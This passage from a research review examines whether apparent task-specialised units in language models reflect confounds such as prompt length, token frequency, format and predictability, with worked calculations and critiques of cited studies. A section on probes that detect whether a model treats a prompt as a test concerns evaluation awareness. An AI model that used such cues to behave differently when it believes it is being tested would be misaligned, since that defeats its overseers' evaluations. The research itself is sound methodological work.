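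If they are right, failing to find specialised neurons is poor evidence against specialisation. This could apply to the seven models in which ablating the reasoning units that AlKhamissi and colleagues identified had no special effect. The specialisation view also becomes harder to refute, because there are far more combinations of neurons than single neurons, and searching them all gives more chances to find a separation that reflects the training sentences. Testing on new sentences reduces that risk, but sentences built the same way would have the same confounds.

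## The case for confounds: prompt length

Prompts for different tasks often differ in length. A mathematics problem has to include its numbers, while a request for an explanation can be two words long. When lengths differ, any statistic that varies with the number of tokens will also differ between tasks.

Length has been a confound in research on detecting hallucinations, answers in which a model makes things up. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) reports that hallucination in the HaluEval benchmark correlates with response length at r = 0.70, so any statistic that tracks length will seem to detect hallucinations. In two other benchmarks, MedHallu and TruthfulQA, the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.21 and −0.13. A detector that worked on HaluEval only because it tracked length would be slightly more likely to flag accurate answers than hallucinated ones on the other two.

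We can see how much a statistic depends on length by imagining a model with no specialisation and changing only the number of tokens.

### Attention entropy

In a left-to-right model, attention entropy at position $i$ is at most $\ln i$, as *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) notes. Adding up these maximum values for a prompt of $n$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln i=\ln(n!)$$

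This ceiling is 15.1 for 10 tokens and 42.3 for 20, so doubling the length nearly triples it. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, where every token can attend to every other, the ceiling is $n\ln n$, which rises from 23.0 to 59.9.

Real attention heads usually have less than the maximum entropy, but their summed entropy still tends to grow with prompt length. For example, a head that always splits its weight equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at every position after the first, so its total is almost proportional to the number of tokens.

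Averaging over positions instead of summing removes only part of the problem. The average ceiling for a left-to-right model is $\ln(n!)/n$, which rises 40%, from 1.51 for 10 tokens to 2.12 for 20, while the summed ceiling rises 180%.

A better correction is to divide the entropy at each position by the ceiling for that position, leaving out the first position, where the ceiling is zero. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses this normalised entropy as its default. The ceiling no longer grows with length, but the normalised value can still grow. A head computes a score for each position and gives that position a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The table shows the entropy at the last token of a prompt for three simple heads, with the normalised value in brackets.

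| What the head does | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all tokens equally | 2.30 (1.00) | 4.61 (1.00) |
| Scores one token 3 points above the rest | 1.30 (0.56) | 4.27 (0.93) |
| Splits its weight between two tokens | 0.69 (0.30) | 0.69 (0.15) |

Each head follows the same rule at both lengths. Normalising completely removes the length trend in the first head, leaves an upward trend in the second and creates a downward trend in the third.

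There are theoretical reasons to expect behaviour like the second head's. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if all scores are between $-B$ and $B$, entropy is at least $\ln n-2B$, so it must eventually grow with length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows that normalised entropy then approaches 1. Both results concern very long inputs, though, and for a ten-token prompt the lower bound is often below zero. There is also evidence of heads more like the third. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* found that most heads had the same entropy at every position in a model that had no position encodings and whose scores had been rescaled for longer inputs.

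Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They measured attention entropy at the same last 16 tokens of 100 passages while increasing the amount of preceding text. In a 345-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 with 8,000 tokens of context to 7.07 with 64,000. As a share of the maximum possible at each length, it rose from about 0.49 to 0.64. The model had trained only on contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, so the rise may be smaller within that range. The effect also depends on the architecture. In two models whose attention selects a fixed number of text blocks, the average change was only 0.2 to 0.3.

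*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also tries restricting entropy to the first 256 visible positions and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. This controls for length well in long texts but has no effect on prompts under 256 tokens, because all their positions are included.

The problem extends to entropies of the model's internal states. *Layer by Layer* (2025) used entropy to measure how varied the token vectors within a prompt are in Pythia-410M. This entropy rose with prompt length, though more slowly after normalisation.

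### Massive activations and attention sinks

Averaging activations over tokens creates a different problem, because the first token is often unlike all the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in many models a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. A short input produced about 40,000 activations in that layer, and at most four were massive. These were always in the same two units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appeared only at the first token.

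Suppose that activations have a size of 1,000 at the first token and 10 at every other token. The average over $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1000+10(n-1)}{n}$$

The average activation across tokens is 208 for a five-token prompt and 29.8 for a 50-token prompt. This sevenfold difference arises only because the first token makes up a larger share of the shorter prompt's average.

The same effect could mislead a localizer that averages over tokens. Across 100 texts, the peak activation of the larger of the two massive units in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. If we count its activation on every other token as zero, the unit averages 256 on ten-token prompts and 213 on twelve-token prompts, with standard deviations of about 14 and 12. A two-token difference in length then produces a Cohen's d of about 3.3, which is a huge effect. The same coordinate stays massive through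 most layers, so a localizer that treats each layer's coordinates as separate units would select it repeatedly.

These activations also show that the size of a unit's response reveals little about its function. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they fixed the activations at their usual values, accuracy didn't change. The model needs these activations, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the particular text.

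*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how massive activations arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies a fixed transformation to it, whatever the prompt. These transformations turn the token's state towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward networks amplify enormously. Later layers make only small changes to the affected units, so the huge values persist until layers near the end of the model add roughly equal values of the opposite sign. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can set off the same process because, in the early layers, they also attend mostly to themselves.

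Researchers still disagree about exactly how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly, and links them to one layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) argues that an explanation proposed earlier that year holds for only a few models. It traces the activations to a single input channel of the feed-forward network, which triggers them when its value is extreme enough.

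Not every model has massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found none in OLMo-2-7B. In Google's Gemma models, the pattern depends on whether the input starts with a special token marking the beginning of a text. The software often adds this token automatically, so two research teams could run the same prompts through the same model and get different averages without noticing why.

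Massive activations often accompany attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's state to a standard size. If a few units in a state are enormous, rescaling shrinks the other units to almost nothing, so all tokens with massive activations end up with nearly the same state. Many heads learn to attend to these tokens by default.

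Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the beginning-of-text token on a typical prompt. They argue that these attention sinks stop a deep model from blending its tokens too much. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token, which contributes very little to the head's output, so the head is effectively switched off. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations also help to limit blending.

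However, a model without massive activations may still have attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed their measure of sinks, from 46.0% to 44.7%. The model with this step also predicted text slightly better.

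Concentrating attention on the first token changes how entropy varies with prompt length. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy at the last token is 0.94 for a ten-token prompt and 1.42 for a 100-token prompt, a much smaller rise than if it spread all its weight evenly. But its normalised entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.31. A researcher who normalised entropy to control for length might conclude that this head attends more selectively to the longer prompt, although it follows the same rule in both.

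### Maximum, last token and near-zero values

Taking the maximum activation avoids dilution by averaging, but longer prompts give a unit more chances to respond. If a unit fires on a random 2% of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once in a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$1-0.98^{n}$$

A unit that fires at random on 2% of tokens has an 18% chance of firing at least once in a 10-token prompt and an 87% chance in a 100-token prompt. Given one prompt of each length, it will fire only in the longer one 71% of the time and only in the shorter one 2% of the time. A method that ranks texts by maximum activation, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, would therefore rate this unit as a good detector of whichever category has longer texts. Real units don't fire at random, and nearby tokens often activate the same ones, so the numbers will differ in practice, but the bias towards longer texts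 is hard to avoid.

Prompt length can still confound comparisons that use only the last token, even though this gives one activation per prompt. In a left-to-right model, the last token's position is the length of the prompt, and models often represent position. Hu and colleagues trained small networks to predict a token's position from its internal state. Their average error was 15% to 47% lower than that of always guessing the same position, depending on the model's position encoding. A unit that helps encode position would therefore have different last-token activations for short and long prompts, whatever their subject.

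Massive activations can also affect the last token. In LLaMA2-7B, the full stop ending "Explain photosynthesis." would have a massive activation because it is the first full stop in the text, but the question mark ending "What is the capital of France?" would not. Making the prompts equally long wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from punctuation.

Prompt length can change the share of near-zero activations if researchers average over tokens before counting. Counting each token's activations separately gives about the same share at any length, if the tokens are otherwise similar. Averaging each unit's activations over tokens first pulls the values towards zero, because positive and negative activations cancel. If the activations are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2.5% of the averages are within 0.01 of zero for ten-token prompts and 8% for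 100-token prompts, so the longer prompts look about three times as sparse.

Prompt length also affects the share of attention weights near zero. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, measure the share below a threshold and argue that longer inputs increase it by concentrating attention on fewer tokens. But the share also rises when attention spreads over more tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a head weights all visible tokens equally. In a 100-token prompt, none of its weights on those tokens are below the threshold, because the smallest is exactly 0.01. In a 1,000-token prompt, 99% are below it, although the head still favours no visible token over another.

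Prompt length can also affect selectivity scores when both categories have prompts of the same length. Suppose a unit's activation on each token is 0.1 standard deviations higher on average for one category. Averaging activations over a longer prompt removes more noise, so if tokens are independent, Cohen's d is $0.1\sqrt{T}$ for prompts of $T$ tokens, which is 0.3 at 10 tokens and 1.0 at 100. Attention does some of this averaging inside the model. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found that the outputs of the first attention layer in Llama-3.2-1B vary less from text to text as the texts get longer. Effects may therefore be larger in a localizer built from long stories than in one built from short sentences, even if the units are no more specialised.

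### The twelve-category study

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report summed attention entropy averaging 196 on mathematics and 47 on scientific explanations, the highest and lowest of their twelve categories. They used only two prompts per category and describe the prompts as consistent in complexity, but they report no token counts and no control for length.

The paper's sample mathematics prompts are longer than its science prompts, and the reported entropy is also higher for mathematics. One mathematics prompt, about a train travelling at 60 mph, has roughly 15 tokens, and the other, "Solve: 2x + 7 = 19", has about ten. The science prompts, "Explain photosynthesis." and "What causes greenhouse effect?", have about five each. For a left-to-right model, the entropy ceiling averages 21.5 for the two mathematics prompts and 4.8 for the two science prompts. These ceilings differ by a factor of 4.5,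 and the reported entropies differ by a factor of 4.2.

The two printed prompts for mathematics total 17 words, compared with 13 for technical code, eight for instruction following and six for science. Across all twelve categories, the rank correlation between this word count and the reported entropy is about 0.72. The main exceptions are language tasks, which have high entropy for their prompt length, and philosophical questions, which have low entropy for theirs.

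Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that all six models had their highest entropy on mathematics. But all six received the same two mathematics prompts. If those prompts were the longest, their length would produce the same agreement.

A bigger problem is that many of the figures are impossible for the prompts as printed. Phi-1, a left-to-right model, has a reported entropy of 231.94 on mathematics. Its maximum for a 70-token prompt is $\ln(70!)$, or about 230.4, so at least one of the two prompts must have had 71 tokens or more. BERT has a higher maximum for a given prompt length, but its reported 217.35 still requires at least 55 tokens. Base-2 logarithms would raise these maximums by 44%, but Phi-1 would still need a prompt of at least 54 tokens.

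Some of the printed prompts are clearly incomplete, such as "A bat and ball cost $1.10", which is only the beginning of a well-known puzzle. The mathematics prompts look complete, but the models may have received longer versions or extra text around them. Alternatively, the program may have calculated something other than the published formula. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their code is available on GitHub, and the code and full prompts would show which explanation is right. Until someone checks them, the match between entropy and printed prompt length is only suggestive, because the actual lengths might be in a different order.

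The other two statistics differ much less between categories. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for the twelve categories and the six models.

| Statistic | Across categories | Across models |
|---|---|---|
| Summed attention entropy | 47.0 to 195.7 | 51.1 to 125.6 |
| Mean final activation | −0.292 to −0.213 | −1.836 to 0.328 |
| Maximum share of near-zero values | 0.223 to 0.251 | 0.036 to 0.616 |

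The range of mean activation is 27 times as wide across models as across categories, and the range of near-zero values is 21 times as wide. A real category effect is still possible, because every model saw every category and small differences could be consistent within each model. But averaging over models is a poor way to find them. BLOOM's mean activation is so far from the others that a change of about a quarter in BLOOM alone between two categories would produce the whole range in the table. Within GPT-2, emotional content had the highest mean activation, at 0.374, with mathematics close behind at 0.363. With only two prompts per category, differences like this could easily come from the particular wording.

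Dilution of a massive first-token activation probably explains little of the variation in the final layer, because most models cancel these activations before that point. It could have a larger effect on averages taken in the middle layers.

Only the summed entropy differs greatly between categories. Differences in prompt length would produce that pattern, but so would a real difference in how the models attend to mathematics. Without token counts or prompts matched for length, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results can't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to length.

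## The case for confounds: token frequency, format and predictability

Two prompts of equal length can still consist of very different tokens. As with the hypothetical neuron that responds only to numbers, a unit's average for a category therefore depends on the mix of tokens there. Let $p_{C,k}$ be the share of category $C$'s tokens that belong to type $k$, and $m_k$ the unit's typical activation on that type. The unit's average for the category is then

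$$\bar a_C=\sum_k p_{C,k}\,m_k$$

Suppose a unit's activation averages 4 on rare tokens and 2 on common ones. Its mean activation is 2.2 on a category with 10% rare tokens and 2.8 on one with 40%, even though it responds to each token the same way in both. If each prompt has ten independently drawn tokens and nothing else varies, Cohen's d is about 2.3, a difference a localizer would easily detect.

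In practice, a unit's activation on a given type of token also depends on the context, so it can differ between categories. For two categories $A$ and $B$, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar a_A-\bar a_B=\sum_k (p_{A,k}-p_{B,k})\,\tilde m_k+\sum_k \tilde p_k\,(m_{A,k}-m_{B,k})$$

Here $\tilde m_k$ and $\tilde p_k$ are the midpoints between the values for $A$ and $B$. The first sum comes from the mix of tokens. Only the second involves different activations on the same type of token. We would expect these differences if the task changed the processing, but format and predictability can also contribute to them.

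Particular tokens can greatly affect a feature's activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* took features that seemed to detect reasoning and inserted each one's most strongly activating tokens into text without any reasoning. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

### Common and rare tokens

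A few tokens make up much of any text. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, sampled a billion tokens from a training corpus and found that 122 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary accounted for 40% of the sample. Most were punctuation marks or short grammatical words like "of". During training, a model therefore processes and predicts these tokens far more often than any others, which affects its activations.

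In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found such an effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two older bidirectional models. They studied outlier dimensions, units whose values are far larger than those of other units in the same layer. Disabling the two that matter most in BERT, in every layer, changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters but cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling two random units had no effect.

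Puccetti and colleagues then measured the size of these units' activations on each token of Wikipedia text and compared it with how often the token appears in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random units. It peaked in the middle layers for one outlier dimension and in the early layers for the other. Tokens with large values in these units also tended to receive attention from most other tokens, so token frequency may affect attention statistics too.

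Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch to test whether token frequency causes outlier dimensions. Two used ordinary text, with different numbers of the special token that separates sentences. For the third, they replaced half of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. Removing the most damaging outlier dimension lowered the first two models' scores on the same test by 12.7 and 31.8 percentage points, but lowered the third's by only 2.4. This suggests that the uneven frequency of tokens helps create outlier dimensions. However, the replacements also garbled the text and made the third model less accurate to begin with. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result.

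BERT's outlier dimensions track the frequency of the token the model is reading. In many newer models, outlier dimensions in the last layer influence which token the model predicts. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, had eight left-to-right models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. In each model, between 4 and 38 of the several thousand last-layer units had extreme values on at least half of the passages.

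Pythia-12B has 36 of these units. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept these 36 units and set the rest of the layer to zero, Pythia predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for about 30% of the passages. Favouring common tokens is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone were the right answer 7.5% of the time.

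The outlier dimensions raise the scores of common tokens even when a different token is correct. When Pythia predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the score for "the", and the other units together have to outweigh this. Those other units should therefore activate differently when the next token is rare, whatever the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's mean activation also comes from the last layer, although they studied much smaller models, which may work differently.

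Only five of the eight models used outlier dimensions in this way. Of the other three, removing these dimensions barely affected accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and reduced the variety of predictions in Stable-12B. Puccetti and colleagues also found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common tokens after they removed its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain this. Researchers can therefore expect token frequency to affect activations, but can't assume the effect has the same size or direction in every model.

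### Punctuation and other function tokens

Zhang, Lin and Li call the 122 most common tokens "function tokens" and argue that models use them to gather information from earlier in the text. They ran Gemma2-9B on about 5 million tokens, split its activations into roughly a million sparse autoencoder features, and recorded every feature that each token activated at least once. Together, the ten most common tokens, which include the full stop, the comma, "the" and the line break, activated 49% of the features in an early layer, 76% in a middle layer and 68% in a late layer.

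These figures probably exaggerate the special role of function tokens. A feature counts even if a token activates it only once, and a full stop has far more chances to do so than a word like "Tokyo". A fairer comparison would use the same number of occurrences of each token.

Their examples are more convincing. They gave a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" One feature activated at "Chinese" and another at "Russia", and both reactivated at function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the line break. When the question was about the UK, the same function tokens activated a different combination of features. In another test, they artificially activated the features for Chinese and the UK at the final line break of a prompt asking where Mount Fuji is. The model answered "UK", in Chinese.

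If one task category contains more full stops and line breaks than another, any feature that tends to be active on those tokens will have a different average activation in each category. But the same line break can also have very different activations depending on the request before it, which the mix of tokens can't explain.

### Format

Format is the layout of a prompt, including its template, line breaks, answer options, and any special tokens that mark speaker turns in a chat. It can affect activations even when the wording of the question stays the same. For example, a model has to predict an option letter at the end of a multiple-choice question, but a word or a number at the end of an open question. The last token's activations will probably reflect this difference whatever the subject of the question.

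Chat formatting can also change which token comes last. In Gemma's chat format, the prompt ends with a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn. A study that records the last token would compare line breaks with full stops if it used this format for coding questions but gave the model stories as plain text. Using the format for all prompts would make the last token a line break every time.

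Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how easily format and task can be confounded. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one intended to test deduction, one induction and one inference to the best explanation. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the kind of reasoning from the model's activations. At layer 32 of 40, it was right every time. But the benchmarks also differed in format, since one offered two possible answers and the others offered four.

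When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, number of options and response length, the probe's accuracy at distinguishing kinds of reasoning fell from 100% to chance. Their conclusion that format explains the whole separation goes too far, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one kind of reasoning. Removing the average differences between benchmarks also removes those between kinds of reasoning, so the probe was almost bound to fail. The original 100% is equally uninformative, since a probe could have reached it by recognising the benchmarks.

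*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two factors more successfully. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as an ordinary request. Devbunova trained one such probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and real user messages of similar length, then tried it on user messages rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova also trained a second probe on both formats in both contexts. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

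| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the layout. Rewriting the user messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second probe was much less sensitive to layout, which suggests that the activations also contain some information about context. However, all the user messages came from one collection and all the conversational test items from another, so the second probe may have learned to detect the usual topics of each source.

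Instructions can also be a confound. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that asking a model to classify its input makes its activations easier to separate, largely regardless of the criterion, and even with meaningless labels such as "A" and "B". If one category of prompts asks for a label and another for free writing, some of the difference in activation may come from choosing a label.

### Predictability

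Tokens vary in how predictable they are from context. After "2 + 2 =", a model can assign "4" a probability close to 1, but after "She opened the door and saw a", many tokens are plausible. Predictability is distinct from frequency. "States" is much rarer than "the", but it is nearly certain after "United". "The" is the most natural continuation of "He walked into", but "a" and "his" are also quite likely.

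The model's confidence has to come from its activations. A left-to-right model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying its last-layer activations by a set of weights for that token and adding up the results. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by $g$, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 99% when they differ by 4.6. To move from 50% to 99%, the model has to change its last-layer activations, using information from earlier layers. A unit that helps widen the gap could be more active on arithmetic than on stories just because arithmetic has more predictable answers. Where a prompt ends could have the same effect. A story that stops after "Once upon a" leaves the model far more certain about the next word than one that stops a word later.

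A model's activations may also depend on how well it predicted the token it has just read. This is the concern with the ungrammatical sentences that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used. The mechanism behind predictability's effect is clearer than the size of that effect on typical comparisons. Macocco and colleagues measured how activations produce predictions, but did not compare prompt categories.

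### Sentences and non-words

All three confounds could affect the contrast between sentences and non-words that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to find a language network. Most models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, this method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of tokens into a new one. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones often remain in pieces. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "bulbs" whole but splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips" (*Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, 2023).

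Non-words rarely appear in training text, so tokenizers typically split them into several fragments, as *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) points out. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared real words with non-words derived from them and found that the non-word more often had the higher token count, although the reverse was not unusual. A list of 12 non-words will therefore tend to have more tokens than a 12-word sentence, and it will lack the very common function words that English sentences contain.

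AlKhamissi and colleagues dealt with the difference in length by cutting off each stimulus after 12 tokens. Byte-pair tokens don't cross spaces, so 12 words take up at least 12 tokens, and the cut should make all the stimuli equally long. But if non-words average 2.5 tokens each, the model receives fewer than five of them, and the last may be cut short, while a sentence of common words remains almost intact. The localizer uses only the last token, so it will often compare a whole English word with a fragment of a non-word. The mixture formula still applies, but its shares now refer to the last tokens of the 240 stimuli in each set.

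Fragments also require extra processing. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how Llama2-7B combines the two halves of a split word. Copying the output of one early attention layer at the second half of the word from one run of the model into another closed 51% of the gap between the runs, compared with only 6% for ordinary pairs of words like "the cat". The experiment used real words, but a model may well combine fragments of invented words in a similar way.

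There is also evidence that tokens alone don't explain the difference between words and non-words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) created non-words by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words, keeping each token in its usual position, so that "ing" still came at the end. A classifier using Llama2-7B's activations at the last token could distinguish the real words from the shuffled ones with up to 90% accuracy. The model might have something like a mental dictionary, or its activations might reflect how common the sequence of tokens is, since "ing" is much more likely after "direct" than after an arbitrary fragment.

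The other stimuli that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Roughly constant | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and scrambled sentences | Words and most tokens | Order, grammar, predictability |
| Nonsense sentences and scrambled nonsense | Non-words and most tokens | Order, grammar, predictability |
| Sentences and equations, code or random characters | Number of tokens | Types of token, format, predictability |

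The language units responded more to sentences than to scrambled sentences. Overall token frequency is unlikely to explain this, because both contain the same words. But scrambling changes which word comes last, and can put a word there that rarely ends an English sentence, such as "the". This would matter if the researchers measured these responses at the last token, as they did in the localizer.

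Scrambling also makes text less predictable. Ordinary sentences are probably the easiest of the four conditions for a model to predict and scrambled nonsense the hardest, with the other two in between. The language units' responses follow roughly the same order, so a unit that tracked only predictability could produce a similar pattern. The comparisons with equations, code and random characters rule out token count as an explanation but not token frequency, because a unit that responds to common English words would respond less to all three.

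Outlier dimensions could also complicate the ablation results. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't match their random control units to the language units by activation size. If the language units include outlier dimensions, some of the damage from removing them could come from losing a few units that matter for almost everything the model does. Comparing the language units with a list of outlier dimensions would show whether this is a serious problem.

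### Specialised for a different job

A defender of specialisation could reply that many of these confounds are examples of specialisation. Macocco and colleagues take this view of outlier dimensions, which they call "a specialized mechanism" for predicting common tokens. The way these dimensions develop during training supports their view. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already relied heavily on common words, predicting just 667 different tokens. By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions. At step 16,000, removing its outlier dimensions lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%. Macocco and colleagues suggest that favouring common words had become concentrated in a few units, which left the others free to respond to context.

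This counts against the view that all units do much the same thing, but it doesn't support the claim that a unit specialises in stories. Suppose a unit makes "the" more likely, and a localizer selects it because stories contain "the" more often than equations do. The unit specialises in predicting "the" rather than in stories, so removing it should also make "the" harder to predict in a geometry proof. Similarly, the attention layer that joins split words might look like a chemistry component, because chemical names often split into many tokens.

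The defender can also argue that controlling for tokens removes too much. Arithmetic problems need numbers, so a unit that helps with addition will probably be more active where there are digits. A correction that removes every difference associated with digits could also remove the evidence for that unit. Similarly, when Sahoo and colleagues removed the differences between benchmarks, they also removed any difference between kinds of reasoning. A better comparison would keep the digits and change the task, for example by comparing sums with lists of dates and phone numbers.

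## Whether differences survive matched prompts

If a confound explains a difference in activation, removing the confound should remove the difference. Researchers can choose prompts with similar length and vocabulary, correct for these properties statistically, or edit the text itself. Every method leaves some other explanation open, so it matters a lot which one a study used.

### Matching and regression

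Matching means selecting prompts so that a property has the same distribution in both categories. Devbunova did this for length when training the first of the two probes for detecting tests. The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median user message was 113. To match them, Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

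Although these prompts are matched by character count, a multiple-choice question and a chat message of 250 characters may still contain different numbers of tokens. Matching also overrepresents long user messages, because user messages tend to be shorter than benchmark questions. Results for long messages may not hold for typical ones.

Frequency is harder to match than length. Two sets of prompts can have the same average token frequency even if one contains many more very rare tokens. It is safer to match the whole distribution, or to swap individual words for others of similar frequency, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did.

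The tightest form of matching is the minimal pair, in which two prompts differ by only a word or two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of roughly this kind to build a probe for detecting tests. The prompts in each pair share a task and style and are similar in length, but one presents the task as a user's request and the other mentions a benchmark or test. Topic and length therefore can't explain what the probe detects, though the words "benchmark" and "test" still could. It helps that the researchers also evaluated the probe on four datasets that share no prompts with the pairs.

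Where matching is impractical, researchers can measure the confounds and include them in a regression:

$$a_j=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{task}_j+\beta_2\,\text{length}_j+\beta_3\,\text{frequency}_j+\varepsilon_j$$

Here $a_j$ is a unit's activation on prompt $j$, $\text{task}_j$ is 1 for one category and 0 for the other, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the residual. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how much the unit's activation would differ between the categories if their prompts had the same length and frequency.

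The estimate of $\beta_1$ is only useful if the task categories overlap in length. If task and length have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate's variance is about ten times what it would be with no correlation, so the study needs about ten times as many prompts for the same precision. If they are perfectly correlated, no number of prompts is enough. Sahoo and colleagues had this problem with benchmarks that each contained a single kind of reasoning.

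The regression also has to fit the actual relationship between prompt length and average activation, which may not be linear. In the earlier example of a massive first-token activation, the average was 208 for five-token prompts and 29.8 for 50-token prompts. A straight line between these values predicts 188 for ten-token prompts, but the true average is 109. A category of ten-token prompts would therefore seem to have unusually low activation even after the correction for length.

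de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used regression to rule out some specific alternatives. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. In each model, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for sums in digits. They then measured how much those neurons contributed to the model's answer on each sum in words. Models were more likely to get a sum right when the contribution was larger.

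This could simply mean that everything works better on easy problems. The analysis of Llama-3.1-8B therefore also included two measures of the model's confidence and the outputs of two probes trained to predict correct answers. The neurons' contribution remained a significant predictor in all three languages. In English it accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness, nearly as much as the best measure of confidence, at 11.9%. In Spanish it accounted for 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for the best measure of confidence. The five predictors did not include the number of terms and digits in each sum, which could affect both accuracy and the neurons' contribution.

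### Crossing task with format

Researchers can separate two properties that usually occur together by collecting prompts with every combination of them, which is called crossing. Devbunova crossed context (test or ordinary request) with format (benchmark or conversation). The effect of context is the difference between tests and ordinary requests within each format, averaged over the two formats. The effect of format is calculated the same way.

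For the first probe, trained only on benchmark questions and user messages, context has an effect of about 2 percentage points and format about 97. For the second probe, trained on all four combinations, context has an effect of about 96 points and format about 3. Results were similar in every layer Devbunova reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

The second probe may still have relied on where each set of prompts came from. The conversational tests are opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a comprehension test set, without the rest of the dialogue or the question. Very little in such a line identifies it as a test, so a probe that classifies all of them correctly has probably learned to recognise MuTual. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote all the benchmark-style versions of user messages, while the real benchmark questions came from published datasets, so the probe could separate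 the two by style.

Rewriting prompts can introduce new confounds. Some of DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice versions initially included a filled-in answer, and the first probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as tests. With the answers removed, the figure rose to about 94%.

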